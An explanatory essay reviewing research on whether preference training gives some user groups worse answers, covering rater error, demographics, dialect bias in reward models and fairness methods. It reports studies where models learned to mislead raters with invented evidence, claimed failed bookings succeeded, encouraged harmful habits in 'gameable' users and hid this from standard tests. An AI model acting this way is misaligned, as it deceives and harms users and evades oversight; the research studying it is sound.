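Raters miss many errors no matter who asks the question. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed early on that training can make wrong answers more convincing. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training on people's judgements.) The researchers trained two small models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice, and the other wrote Python programs.

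For the questions, the reward came from a reward model trained either on people's judgements of similar arguments or on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the task and 0 otherwise. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average.

They then hired 35 experienced readers, all native English speakers, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. Readers had three minutes to judge each answer, students had ten minutes to judge each program, and both groups earned more for correct judgements. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, which few people can read in three minutes.

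| Task and source of reward | Judgements that were wrong, before training | After | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, although the outputs were barely more accurate. In the first row, people's judgments of the trained model's outputs were less accurate than random guessing. The question-answering model learned to support wrong answers with consistent arguments and plausible invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test the students tried.

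Later work casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) reported that the original code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages at all, so they could reward only how an argument sounded. Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with a newer model, the full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but it stayed close to chance when they removed the information again.

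Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming prompts. They still consider the underlying risk plausible, and add that production systems have learned to mislead people, but from users' feedback rather than paid annotators' feedback.

The corrected run fits the incentive argument fairly well. A model learned to answer correctly when the reward could depend on correctness, and it learned very little when neither it nor the reward model could see the evidence. Because the language model had lost the passage too, the run doesn't cleanly compare good and bad raters. The errors in the code don't affect the first column of the table, where experienced readers with the passage in front of them got about four in ten judgements wrong before any preference training.

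Imperfect raters can still improve a model. Bai and colleagues found that training on crowdworkers' choices improved their larger models on all but one of the standard language tests they used. None of these experiments compared raters of different ability, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their study. The experiments therefore show that *v* can be low, but not that it is lower for some users than for others.

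### How much a rater's background explains

It matters more which raters handle which users' prompts if raters' backgrounds affect their judgements. The raters behind well-known datasets are seldom typical of the public. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites earlier research which found that language datasets align disproportionately with the views of younger, white, college-educated Westerners.

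Studies disagree about how much raters' backgrounds matter. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Pei and Jurgens had 262 people rate Reddit comments for offensiveness on a five-point scale. Black raters' scores were 0.18 points higher than the comparison group's, and Hispanic raters' were 0.41 points lower. Women's scores did not differ significantly from men's. Maurer and colleagues reanalysed these ratings and a second dataset, on hate speech, and found that no rater characteristic had a clear effect of its own in either.

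The difference probably comes from how the two analyses treat individual raters. Each person in the 2023 study rated about 50 comments. If a group has only ten raters and two of them are unusually lenient, their hundred ratings can make the whole group look lenient. Maurer and colleagues gave every rater a separate baseline, so the analysis could attribute that leniency to the two people. The effects that remained in the Reddit data came mostly from the wording of the comments, along with two combined effects. One was that hateful words raised the scores given by older raters more than those given by younger ones.

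That combined effect is closer to what a quality gap requires than a difference in averages is. Suppose a rater from group *g* gives an answer of quality *q* a score of

$$a_g + b_g\,q$$

If only *a* differs, one group rates more generously, and the difference cancels like any constant added to every score. If *b* differs, one group's ratings respond more strongly to quality, and so does the reward that a model learns from them. Most published differences between groups are differences in *a*. Age affects how sensitive raters are to hateful words, which is a difference in *b*, but it concerns offensiveness, not accuracy.

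Other studies mostly find that raters' backgrounds have a modest influence on their judgements. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation in judgements of sexism to differences between the tweets, which leaves 8% for raters' demographics and random error together. One group can still differ greatly from another when demographics explain little of the overall variation. In the same data, the odds that a rater from Africa called a tweet sexist were 0.06 times those of the comparison group.

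*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) describes an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, income, politics and similar attributes explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), adding demographic information to a program that predicted individual ratings cut its average error from 0.88 to 0.79 points, and adding the raters' survey answers as well cut it to 0.69.

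Some research on advice also found little difference between groups. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked raters which of several possible actions they would support. Across about 23,000 ratings, support for actions that showed a given trait was similar in every demographic group recorded, although most raters lived in the United States or Britain. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the five Community Alignment countries and found that people within each country differed widely in whether they preferred traditional or secular answers. A rater's country is therefore a weak guide to which answer that rater will choose.

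*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) asked raters about helpfulness, which is closer to answer quality than offensiveness is. The study recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender, and everyone's prompts came from the same set. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black raters scored them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white raters did. But gender, politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on ratings of helpfulness. Only age did. People aged 51 to 60 rated answers about 41% less helpful than the youngest group did.

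The study also measured how much raters within each group agreed with one another about toxicity, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The figures were 0.44 for Black raters and 0.35 for white raters, 0.39 for liberals and 0.33 for conservatives, and 0.38 for both men and women. If low agreement reflects noise, as in Phelps's model, no group's ratings were much noisier than another's. However, these figures don't measure accuracy, because raters can agree on a wrong answer.

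### Training on different groups' ratings

Ali and colleagues then trained seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Another AI model scored the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white raters' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black raters'. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on ratings of one quality did not affect scores for the others. A model trained on women's ratings of toxicity, for example, scored no higher or lower for emotional awareness.

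Black raters gave higher scores for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower. One possible reason is that raters who score generously have less room at the top of a five-point scale to separate good answers from excellent ones, which would lower *b* as well as raise *a*. The experiment did not test this. The AI judge may also have shared the other group's idea of emotional awareness.

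Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested whether a more representative group of raters would change a model. From PRISM they drew a panel of 145 raters, much as organisers choose a citizens' assembly, to match American adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. They trained Llama models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on either the panel's choices or everyone's, then compared the models' answers against 75 principles that a representative American panel had written for an earlier project. Models trained on the panel's choices ranked first under all six ranking methods, and their advantage grew with model size. The main experiments used a single panel, so some of the difference may come from which 145 people were drawn.

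Both experiments show that raters' backgrounds can affect a model's behaviour, at least in small models. But each trained model answers every user in the same way. A model trained to follow conservatives' ratings also follows them when answering liberals, so the experiments bear on whose tastes a model reflects. For a model to learn to give some groups worse answers, the ratings would have to vary with a cue in the prompt, as they might if each group rated answers to its own questions. Both experiments also measured values or manners rather than whether answers were correct and complete.

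A model can learn from raters' different preferences only if the answers they compare also differ. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 models gave very similar answers to everyday prompts. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four answers included none that reflected traditional values or none that stressed security over self-expression. Standard training methods then failed to capture some people's preference for such answers. Asking one model to write four answers with diverse values largely solved the problem. The same limit applies to the quality of answers, as in the earlier example of a developer whose comparisons contained mostly weak ones.

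### Tired and inconsistent raters

A rater's background is fairly stable, but the same person may judge differently at the end of a hard week. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a framework for auditing preference data for such changes. They let *s* stand for a rater's state, including mood and attention. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, as the reward model learns it, is then an average over the states in which raters worked:

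$$\bar{p}(A \succ B) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[p_s(A \succ B)\right]$$

Occasional good and bad days mostly average out over many raters, but a common state that pushes choices in one direction, such as exhaustion, does not. Suppose raters pick the good answer 69% of the time when rested and 55% when exhausted. If they are exhausted half the time, the reward model learns from data in which the good answer is picked 62% of the time, and the reward for quality falls from 0.8 to 0.49.

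Shared working conditions can also make raters' errors correlated, so that extra raters add less information. By a standard formula, *n* raters whose errors have a correlation of ρ provide as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent raters. With a correlation of 0.05, 100 raters provide as much as about 17 independent ones. Checking for disagreement between raters would not reveal an error that they all make.

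The framework is a hypothesis with five testable predictions, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not claim to have found the effect in any deployed model. Most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from people who label harmful content rather than those who compare ordinary answers. Preference datasets often include timestamps but rarely record breaks, workload or what a rater had seen earlier. Exhaustion would add to a quality gap only if it affected ratings for some users' prompts more than others, for example if the team that handled one language also moderated violent content.

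Some choices may not express a judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that people answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. In two preference datasets, they found that inconsistent raters' errors leaned in a particular direction. Removing these raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Developers can also discard too many ratings. When Ali and colleagues kept only the answers on which raters fully agreed, training reduced toxicity by 0.04 on their scale, compared with 0.24 when they kept every rating. Developers therefore need to distinguish raters who contradict themselves from raters who disagree with other people. They can't detect either if each answer has only one rating.

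### AI raters and dialect

An AI rater brings the same knowledge to every prompt, so its ability to check a fact should not depend much on who asked. But it may still respond to how the asker writes. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models from nine organisations yes-or-no questions about 35 pairs of short texts. Each pair gave the same content in standard American English and in African American English. The table gives the average difference in the share of "yes" answers.

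| Question | Difference for African American English, in percentage points | Models that differed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −30.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Is the text angry? | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

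These are large effects. The models' judgements about professionalism are much easier to defend than those about intelligence, because "professional" arguably describes a social convention in part, and many employers do regard the dialect as unprofessional. The texts were few and written for the experiment, and the models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which their developers have since replaced.

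Names had much smaller effects than dialect. Models judged people with typically Black names to be self-disciplined 6 points less often than people with typically white names, but hireable 3 points more often. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias auditors most often look for, name discrimination in hiring, but have done little to correct bias against dialect.

Comparison can strengthen this bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The two tweets in each pair said the same thing in different dialects. The researchers measured the bias with Cohen's *d*, the average difference between paired scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8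 large.

When the models rated each tweet alone, they rated standard English as more articulate, with *d* ranging from about 0.59 to 0.69, while *d* for determination was below 0.2. When the models saw both tweets together, the gaps widened for most traits, and *d* rose by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. The pattern was less consistent in other versions of Llama. Training one model to give both tweets the same score reduced the bias for about half the traits when it rated tweets alone, but results were mixed when it rated them together.

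This result does not apply directly to preference comparisons, because both answers in a pair normally respond to the same prompt, including any dialect in it. If an AI rater marks both answers down equally because of that dialect, the effect cancels. The side-by-side bias would matter most when one answer copies the user's dialect and the other does not. The rater would then probably favour the answer in standard English, which would discourage tailoring but would not necessarily make answers less accurate.

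A lower opinion of the asker could affect answer quality if it led the AI rater to prefer a simpler or less complete answer. Neither experiment tested this, since the models judged writers and their texts, not answers to those writers. A direct test would use the same good and bad answers each time, change only the dialect of the question, and count how often the AI rater picked the good answer.

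## How reward models score answers to different groups

Raters' choices affect the trained model only through what the reward model learns from them. A reward model can treat two groups differently by scoring every answer to one group lower, or by leaving a smaller gap between the scores of good and bad answers to that group. The table gives invented scores for the same two answers to three versions of a question. The last column assumes, as in the earlier examples, that the base policy is right 60% of the time and β is 2.

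| Version of the question | Good answer | Bad answer | Reward for quality | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group cue | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 88% |
| Cue for group A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 88% |
| Cue for group B | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 69% |

Group A's answers get the lowest scores, but this doesn't make them worse, because a constant added to the score of every answer cancels out when answers are compared. Group B gets the worst answers, even though its scores are the highest. Most published measurements of reward models look at the level of the scores, or at a preference for some style or opinion.

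### Dialect and the better answer

The main exception is a study of dialect, *Rejected Dialects*, in which Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on RewardBench, a public benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. They removed the programming examples, leaving 1,843 prompts, and translated each prompt and both answers into African American English, which they call African American Language. One program applied ten grammar rules, and another changed spellings to reflect pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" In earlier work, speakers of the dialect had judged each grammar rule at least 91% accurate. Students who spoke the dialect rated the respelled texts 4.7 out of 5 for keeping their meaning, but only 3.0 for naturalness.

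A reward model gets a pair of answers right if it scores the better one higher. All 17 models got fewer pairs right after translation. The average fell by 4 percentage points, from about 78% to 74%. Individual drops ranged from 1 to 7 points and were statistically significant for 12 models.

Accuracy on pairs is the closest existing measure of the reward for quality because both depend on the distance between two answers to the same prompt, and neither changes if every score shifts by the same amount. Suppose the distance between the better and the worse answer varies from pair to pair, following a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The share of pairs that the model gets right is then

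$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 78% corresponds to *m*/*s* of 0.77, and 74% to 0.64. If *s* stays the same, the average reward for quality falls by about a sixth. In the running example it would drop from 0.8 to 0.67, and the share of correct answers after training from 88% to 85%.

This conversion is rough because accuracy depends only on which answer scored higher, not on the size of the gap. If translation halved every gap between scores, the reward for quality would halve but accuracy would stay at 78%. Accuracy would fall without any change in the average reward for quality if translation only made the scores noisier.

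It is also unclear how much of the drop has to do with the person asking. Mire and colleagues translated the answers as well as the prompts, and two of the three mistakes they describe came after prompts that were identical in both dialects. One of these prompts was a request for help with blood test results. The reward model gave the higher score to the answer that recommended seeing a professional when the answers were in mainstream English, but to the one that offered to review the results when they were in African American English. Only the dialect of the answers differed, so the asker's dialect cannot explain the change. As in this example, the benchmark's "better" answer is sometimes just the more cautious one.

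Speakers of African American English usually get answers in mainstream English, so the relevant test would be to translate the prompt into African American English and leave both answers unchanged. In a later experiment, Mire and colleagues scored mainstream answers to translated prompts, but they used the scores to measure preference for a dialect. They also assume that the better answer is still better after translation, which they checked only on a limited sample.

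### Different scores for the same answer

Several studies have found differences in how high the scores are. All 17 models that Mire and colleagues tested gave the answers in RewardBench lower scores after translation into African American English, with effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) from 0.44 to 1.03. The pattern did not hold for 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly tweets, in which people had written both versions. Six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American English version higher, and two showed no significant difference. The lower scores on RewardBench may be partly due to awkward machine translation, which could also account for some of the lost accuracy. Mire and colleagues point out that tweets without a prompt are unlike anything these models were trained on, so the second result is also hard to interpret.

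*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) had ten newer reward models, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, score the same correct answer to each reasoning problem twice, once with the problem in standard English and once with it in African American English. Eight of the ten showed a significant difference overall, but its direction depended on the task. Answers to algorithm problems scored 0.43 higher on average when the problem was in standard English, while answers to planning problems scored 0.14 higher when it was in African American English. All the effects were small (*d* ≤ 0.25). In a separate test, single words found only in the dialect texts scored higher than words found only in the standard ones, so the models were not simply penalising dialect vocabulary. Because the main experiment used only one answer to each problem, it cannot measure how much the models reward quality.

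The user's state of mind can also shift the level of the scores. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) had three reward models score identical answers for users with different psychological profiles. The direction of the shift varied between models, and one gave its most favourable scores to the vulnerable user whom another penalised most. Harry and colleagues warn that training could make a language model neglect vulnerable users by accident. But a difference in level would not do this, because it cancels when training compares answers to the same user.

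The group fairness benchmark in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation and another one. It treats researchers in eight disciplines, such as physics and economics, as social groups. Song, Yao and colleagues collected 2,000 papers from each discipline, turned each title into a request to write the abstract, and had eight reward models score the real abstract as the answer. They reason that a fair reward model should give every discipline the same average score, because experts wrote all the abstracts.

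None of the eight reward models scored the disciplines equally. Song and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between group averages with the spread inside each group. A result near 1 means no difference between the groups, and the eight models produced results from 70 to 518. In every model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines differed significantly. However, an economist's abstract differs from a physicist's in topic, vocabulary, notation and perhaps length, and a reward model could be responding to any of these. The benchmark compares different answers to different questions and includes no worse answers, so it can't show whether reward models reward quality less in some disciplines.

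Song and colleagues also conclude that better reward models are fairer. The two models that ranked highest on RewardBench had the smallest gaps between disciplines, at 12% and 10% of the average score, compared with 40% to 263% for the other six. But those six show no clear trend. For example, the model ranked 16th had a gap of 40%, while the one ranked 8th had a gap of 82%. Despite its small gap, the top-ranked model had the second-highest result in the analysis of variance. The percentages also depend on where zero falls on a reward model's scale. If two disciplines average 1 and 2, the gap is 67% of the overall average. Adding 10 to every score would not affect training, but it would cut the gap to 9%.

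### Rewards for a particular kind of answer

Some differences between groups do not cancel, because they affect which of several answers to the same prompt scores highest, but these differences need not involve quality. Mire and colleagues found that all 17 reward models scored answers in mainstream English higher than answers in African American English, even when the prompt was in African American English (*d* from 0.34 to 0.85). Training on these scores would steer conversations towards mainstream English, although an answer in mainstream English can be just as accurate and complete. Some speakers may feel that this treats their dialect as inferior, while others may not want a chatbot to imitate it. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

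The most recent and most informative experiment on this point is in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as Black or white, or as female or male. They used requests where race or gender should not affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a public reward model scored every answer after both versions of the prompt. The researchers kept only answers with no racial or gendered words that would need swapping between versions, so the text scored was identical. The table shows how much higher the same answer scored after the prompt that described a white or male person.

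| Comparison | Answers written for the white or male prompt | Answers written for the Black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| White minus Black | +0.33 | +0.15 |
| Male minus female | +0.38 | +0.09 |

The average of each row, about 0.24, is a difference in level that looks like plain favouritism towards white people and men but has no effect on training. Half the difference between the columns, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, is a bonus that answers get under the prompt they were written for. This bonus affects training because it rewards the language model for answering the two prompts differently, even though they call for the same answer.

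Nobody marked which answers were better, so the bonus doesn't show that the reward for quality differs between groups. Demir and colleagues suggest that a reward model might favour a warm tone for one group and a direct list for another. This could be harmless, or the warm answers could leave out a step. The result also comes from a single reward model, and the person described in a prompt may not always be the one asking.

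Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put short statements such as "I am a woman" in front of answers. Their first measure, a win rate, is how often the reward model chooses one copy of an answer over another copy with a different statement in front. A model that ignored the statements would choose each copy half the time. Their second measure is how much the model's accuracy changes when the better and worse answers start with different statements.

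In their main example, they trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on posts from Reddit's legal advice forum, using upvotes to determine which of two replies readers preferred. The model matched readers' preferences 79% of the time. When two answers were identical except for an added statement, it scored the one with "I am a woman" higher than the one with no statement 99% of the time, and higher than the one with "I am a man" 90% of the time. It scored the answer with "I am black" higher than the one with "I am white" 79% of the time. The next table shows how accuracy changed.

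| Before the better answer | Before the worse answer | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman" | Nothing | +9.0 |
| Nothing | "I am a woman" | −18.0 |
| "I am a woman" | "I am a man" | +5.8 |
| "I am a man" | "I am a woman" | −9.2 |
| "I am a woman" | "I am a woman" | −0.1 |
| "I am a man" | "I am a man" | −0.4 |

These effects are large for a four-word statement, but the statement describes the person answering, not the person asking. The results suggest that training could teach a language model to claim to be a woman when it gives legal advice, which would be a form of reward hacking, but they do not show that the model would answer women's questions differently.

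The last two rows are more relevant to a quality gap. When both answers included the same statement about gender or race, the reward model's accuracy at telling them apart barely changed, and statements about race changed it by at most 0.4 points. This is mild evidence against a difference in how much the model rewards quality for different groups. The evidence would be stronger if the statements had been in the questions.

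The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Reward models trained on Reddit forums gave their highest scores to answers with "I am a woman". Those trained on Anthropic's comparisons of machine-written answers favoured answers with no statement at all. Kumar and colleagues started from seven language models, which had different preferences before this training and similar ones afterwards. They conclude that most of the bias comes from the comparisons rather than from the underlying language model.

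Reward models also favour some opinions over others. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven reward models score the possible answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores for each question into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of respondents. Some models came closer to public opinion overall than others, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models' scores were closest to the answers of people from the South and people with less formal education.

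A constant added to every answer's score also cancels out in this calculation, so these preferences could influence training. A language model trained on them would lean towards some groups' opinions whoever was asking. People who held those opinions could still get worse answers to factual questions.

Elle also found that adding a description of a group to the prompt moved the scores only slightly towards that group's opinions, with effect sizes from 0.06 to 0.15. If group cues don't affect a reward model's scores, the model cannot reward quality differently for different groups. But Elle collected most of these data in 2024, and a single word about race or gender did change the scores of the newer reward model that Demir and colleagues tested.

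### Making the reward model fairer

Kumar and colleagues reduced the effect of their statements by adding three copies of each comparison to the training data, with randomly chosen statements in front of the answers and the preferred answer unchanged. "I am a woman" then appeared about as often before worse answers as before better ones, so it no longer helped the reward model predict the choice. After this training, the statements changed the model's accuracy much less, and its accuracy on the original data stayed about the same. Training with statements about gender also reduced the effect of statements about race, though less than training with statements about race did.

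A developer could treat group cues in questions the same way, by copying each comparison and changing the biography in the prompt. Training on the copies would push the reward model towards the same gap between the scores of good and bad answers for everyone. Like hiding the biography from the reward model, this would discourage tailoring answers to the user.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general method, FARO, which adds fairness constraints to reward model training. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability to each choice a rater actually made, and FARO requires averages of this probability to be nearly equal across groups, in one of three senses.

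| Constraint | What must be nearly equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The average of *p* |
| Equalised odds | The average of *p*, separately for pairs the reward model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks incorrectly |
| Counterfactual fairness | The average of *p* among people who share a trait that may legitimately matter, such as age |

Since *p* depends only on the difference between two scores, all three constraints depend on how much the model rewards whatever raters prefer, not on the overall level of the scores. This makes FARO better suited to the incentive problem than a rule that equalises average scores. During training, violating a constraint adds a penalty that grows for as long as the violation lasts. To save computation, the method compares each group with one reference group, so eight groups need 7 comparisons instead of 28. However, two groups that each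 differ from the reference group by 0.05 may differ from each other by 0.10.

A reward model can meet such a constraint by making one group worse off. For example, raters in the two earlier groups pick the good answer 69% and 55% of the time. Demographic parity might bring both averages to 62%, which gives each group a reward of 0.49 for quality. With β at 2, both groups would then get correct answers 80% of the time, which is 8 percentage points lower than before for the first group and 11 higher for the second.

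Equal rewards do not guarantee equally good answers, either. If the base policy is right 60% of the time for one group and 50% for another, the same reward of 0.8 for quality raises those rates to 88% and 83%. Choi and colleagues prove the weaker result that a policy trained on a FARO reward is at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward, apart from a small error. Part of that error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from the smallest group, so halving that part takes four times as many comparisons.

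They tested the method on three small language models with data from PRISM, where the people rating the answers had also asked the questions. The test questions came from BBQ, a benchmark that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. On those questions, the bias score fell for all three models under all three constraints. The largest drop, from 14.7 to 6.8, was for Google's Gemma 2 with demographic parity. Accuracy fell by at most 1.9 percentage points and sometimes rose.

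Choi and colleagues compared these results with the original language models rather than with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, so some of the improvement may come from PRISM rather than the constraints. BBQ tests what a model assumes about the people described in a question, and a model could pass it while still giving worse answers to some of the people asking. Like a separate bonus for each group, the method requires knowing or guessing which group each comparison came from. It also would not help where raters prefer wrong answers.

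### The missing measurement

None of these studies scored the same good and bad answers after prompts that differ only in a group cue. For two versions of a question, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, the quantity to measure is

$$D = \big[r(x_1, \text{good}) - r(x_1, \text{bad})\big] - \big[r(x_2, \text{good}) - r(x_2, \text{bad})\big]$$

If the reward model lowers the score of every answer to one group by the same amount, *D* is zero. If it scores the good answer about ovulation 0.8 higher than the bad one after the neuroscientist's biography and 0.7 higher after the villager's, *D* is 0.1. In the running example, this would produce 88% correct answers for the neuroscientist and 86% for the villager. Reward models use different scales, so researchers would need to report *D* as a share of the reward for quality when there is no cue.

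The good and bad answers should match in length, tone and dialect, or *D* could reflect a preference for one of those. The pairs should also cover each part of answer quality. A correct answer paired with a wrong one tests accuracy, and a full answer paired with one that omits a step tests completeness. To explain refusals like the villager's, the test would have to pair a correct answer with a polite refusal. The base policy could plausibly give all of these answers in a good test, since training has little effect on answers it is unlikely to give.

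*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different cues for the same group changed language models' average behaviour by different amounts. A reward model might likewise respond to dialect but not to names, so a test would need more than one kind of cue.

Earlier studies have already done much of this work. Demir and colleagues have scored identical answers after paired prompts, and the only step left is to mark which answers are good. Mire and colleagues have scored mainstream answers after prompts in both dialects. If those scores cover both the better and the worse answer to each prompt, comparing the gap between the two scores across dialects would give a first estimate of *D* for dialect.

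## Experiments with training on users' own feedback

A paid rater usually judges answers to a stranger's question, so cues about the asker reveal little about the rater. When a developer trains a model on users' own feedback, such as the thumbs up or thumbs down they give a chatbot's replies, the asker and the rater are the same person, so any cue about the user is also a cue about how they will rate the answer. If someone's wording suggests that they won't notice a mistake, the model will probably lose less reward for making one.

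With thumbs ratings, a user's generosity can also affect the reward. Generosity has no effect on a comparison, because it raises the scores of both answers equally, but a thumb rates only one answer. Suppose two users would each pick the good answer 69% of the time in a comparison. The first gives a thumbs up to 50% of bad answers and 69% of good ones. If the reward is the chance of a thumbs up, a good answer earns 0.19 more than a bad one. The second gives a thumbs up to 90% of bad answers and 95% of good ones, a difference of only 0.05. Training on thumbs could therefore reward quality less for a group that rates more generously, even if its members are just as good at telling answers apart. Converting the probabilities to log-odds before using them as rewards would remove this effect.

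### Four settings with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns when some users reward harmful answers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that already had safety training, and built four settings in which bad behaviour could get approval from users.

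| Setting | What the user brings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A harmful habit, such as gambling, that the user wants to continue | Encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | A request for a booking, which fails because of an error the user can't see | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | Doubts about trying something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
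| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's politics | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Another AI model wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations for these conversations. In each round, Llama answered a sample of them, and a language model playing the user rated every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They adjusted Llama towards the first set and away from the second, then repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need comparisons between answers.

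In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. Llama began giving them within a few rounds, despite its safety training. After training, it told one user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, that stealing medication to sell was a clever plan, and explained how to hide the theft. The booking assistant is like the taxi drivers in Athens in that its customers can't check what they got. But none of them could see the error, so this setting creates no difference between users.

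### Singling out 2% of users

Williams and colleagues then divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to answers that encouraged their habits, and the rest preferred sound advice. Each user's message came with a short profile that described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This result is less surprising given the theorem that Shapira and colleagues proved, which applies to each prompt separately. If the model can tell the two kinds of user apart, it gets the most reward by treating them differently, however few gameable users there are. Having fewer of them only reduces the number of examples the model can learn from.

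The word "gullible" may have made the task too easy, so Williams and colleagues also tried other cues. Because half of the users in these follow-up experiments were gameable, the results don't show that the same cues would work when only 2% of users are gameable.

| How gameable users differed from the rest | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Obvious differences in how they described their problem, with no profile | To target them, faster than with the original profiles |
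| Subtle differences in how they described their problem, with no profile | To target them in two-turn conversations, but it struggled with only one turn |
| Identical openings, so that only the later conversation could differ | To behave harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others |
| A liking for red things in the profile, where other users liked blue | To target them, faster than with the original profiles |

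The colour result is the most relevant to groups of users, because a liking for red has nothing to do with gullibility. The model used it only because it predicted the ratings. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have slowed learning by making the model more careful. In the third test, one in five conversations with users who were not gameable turned harmful, so people who merely resemble gameable users can also get worse answers.

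Standard tests detected little of this behaviour. On two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity, scores often didn't change even when every user in training had been gameable. When 2% of users in the therapy setting were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. A general test seldom contains the cue that triggers the behaviour, and an average over all users would hide a problem that affects one user in fifty.

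When Williams and colleagues let a trained model think in a hidden scratchpad, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so its written reasoning was not a reliable warning either.

### From gameable users to social groups

The experiment shows that training on user feedback can teach a model to target certain users, but the cue that identified those users was a proxy for the feedback itself. Dialect or nationality would work the same way only if it correlated with how users rate answers.

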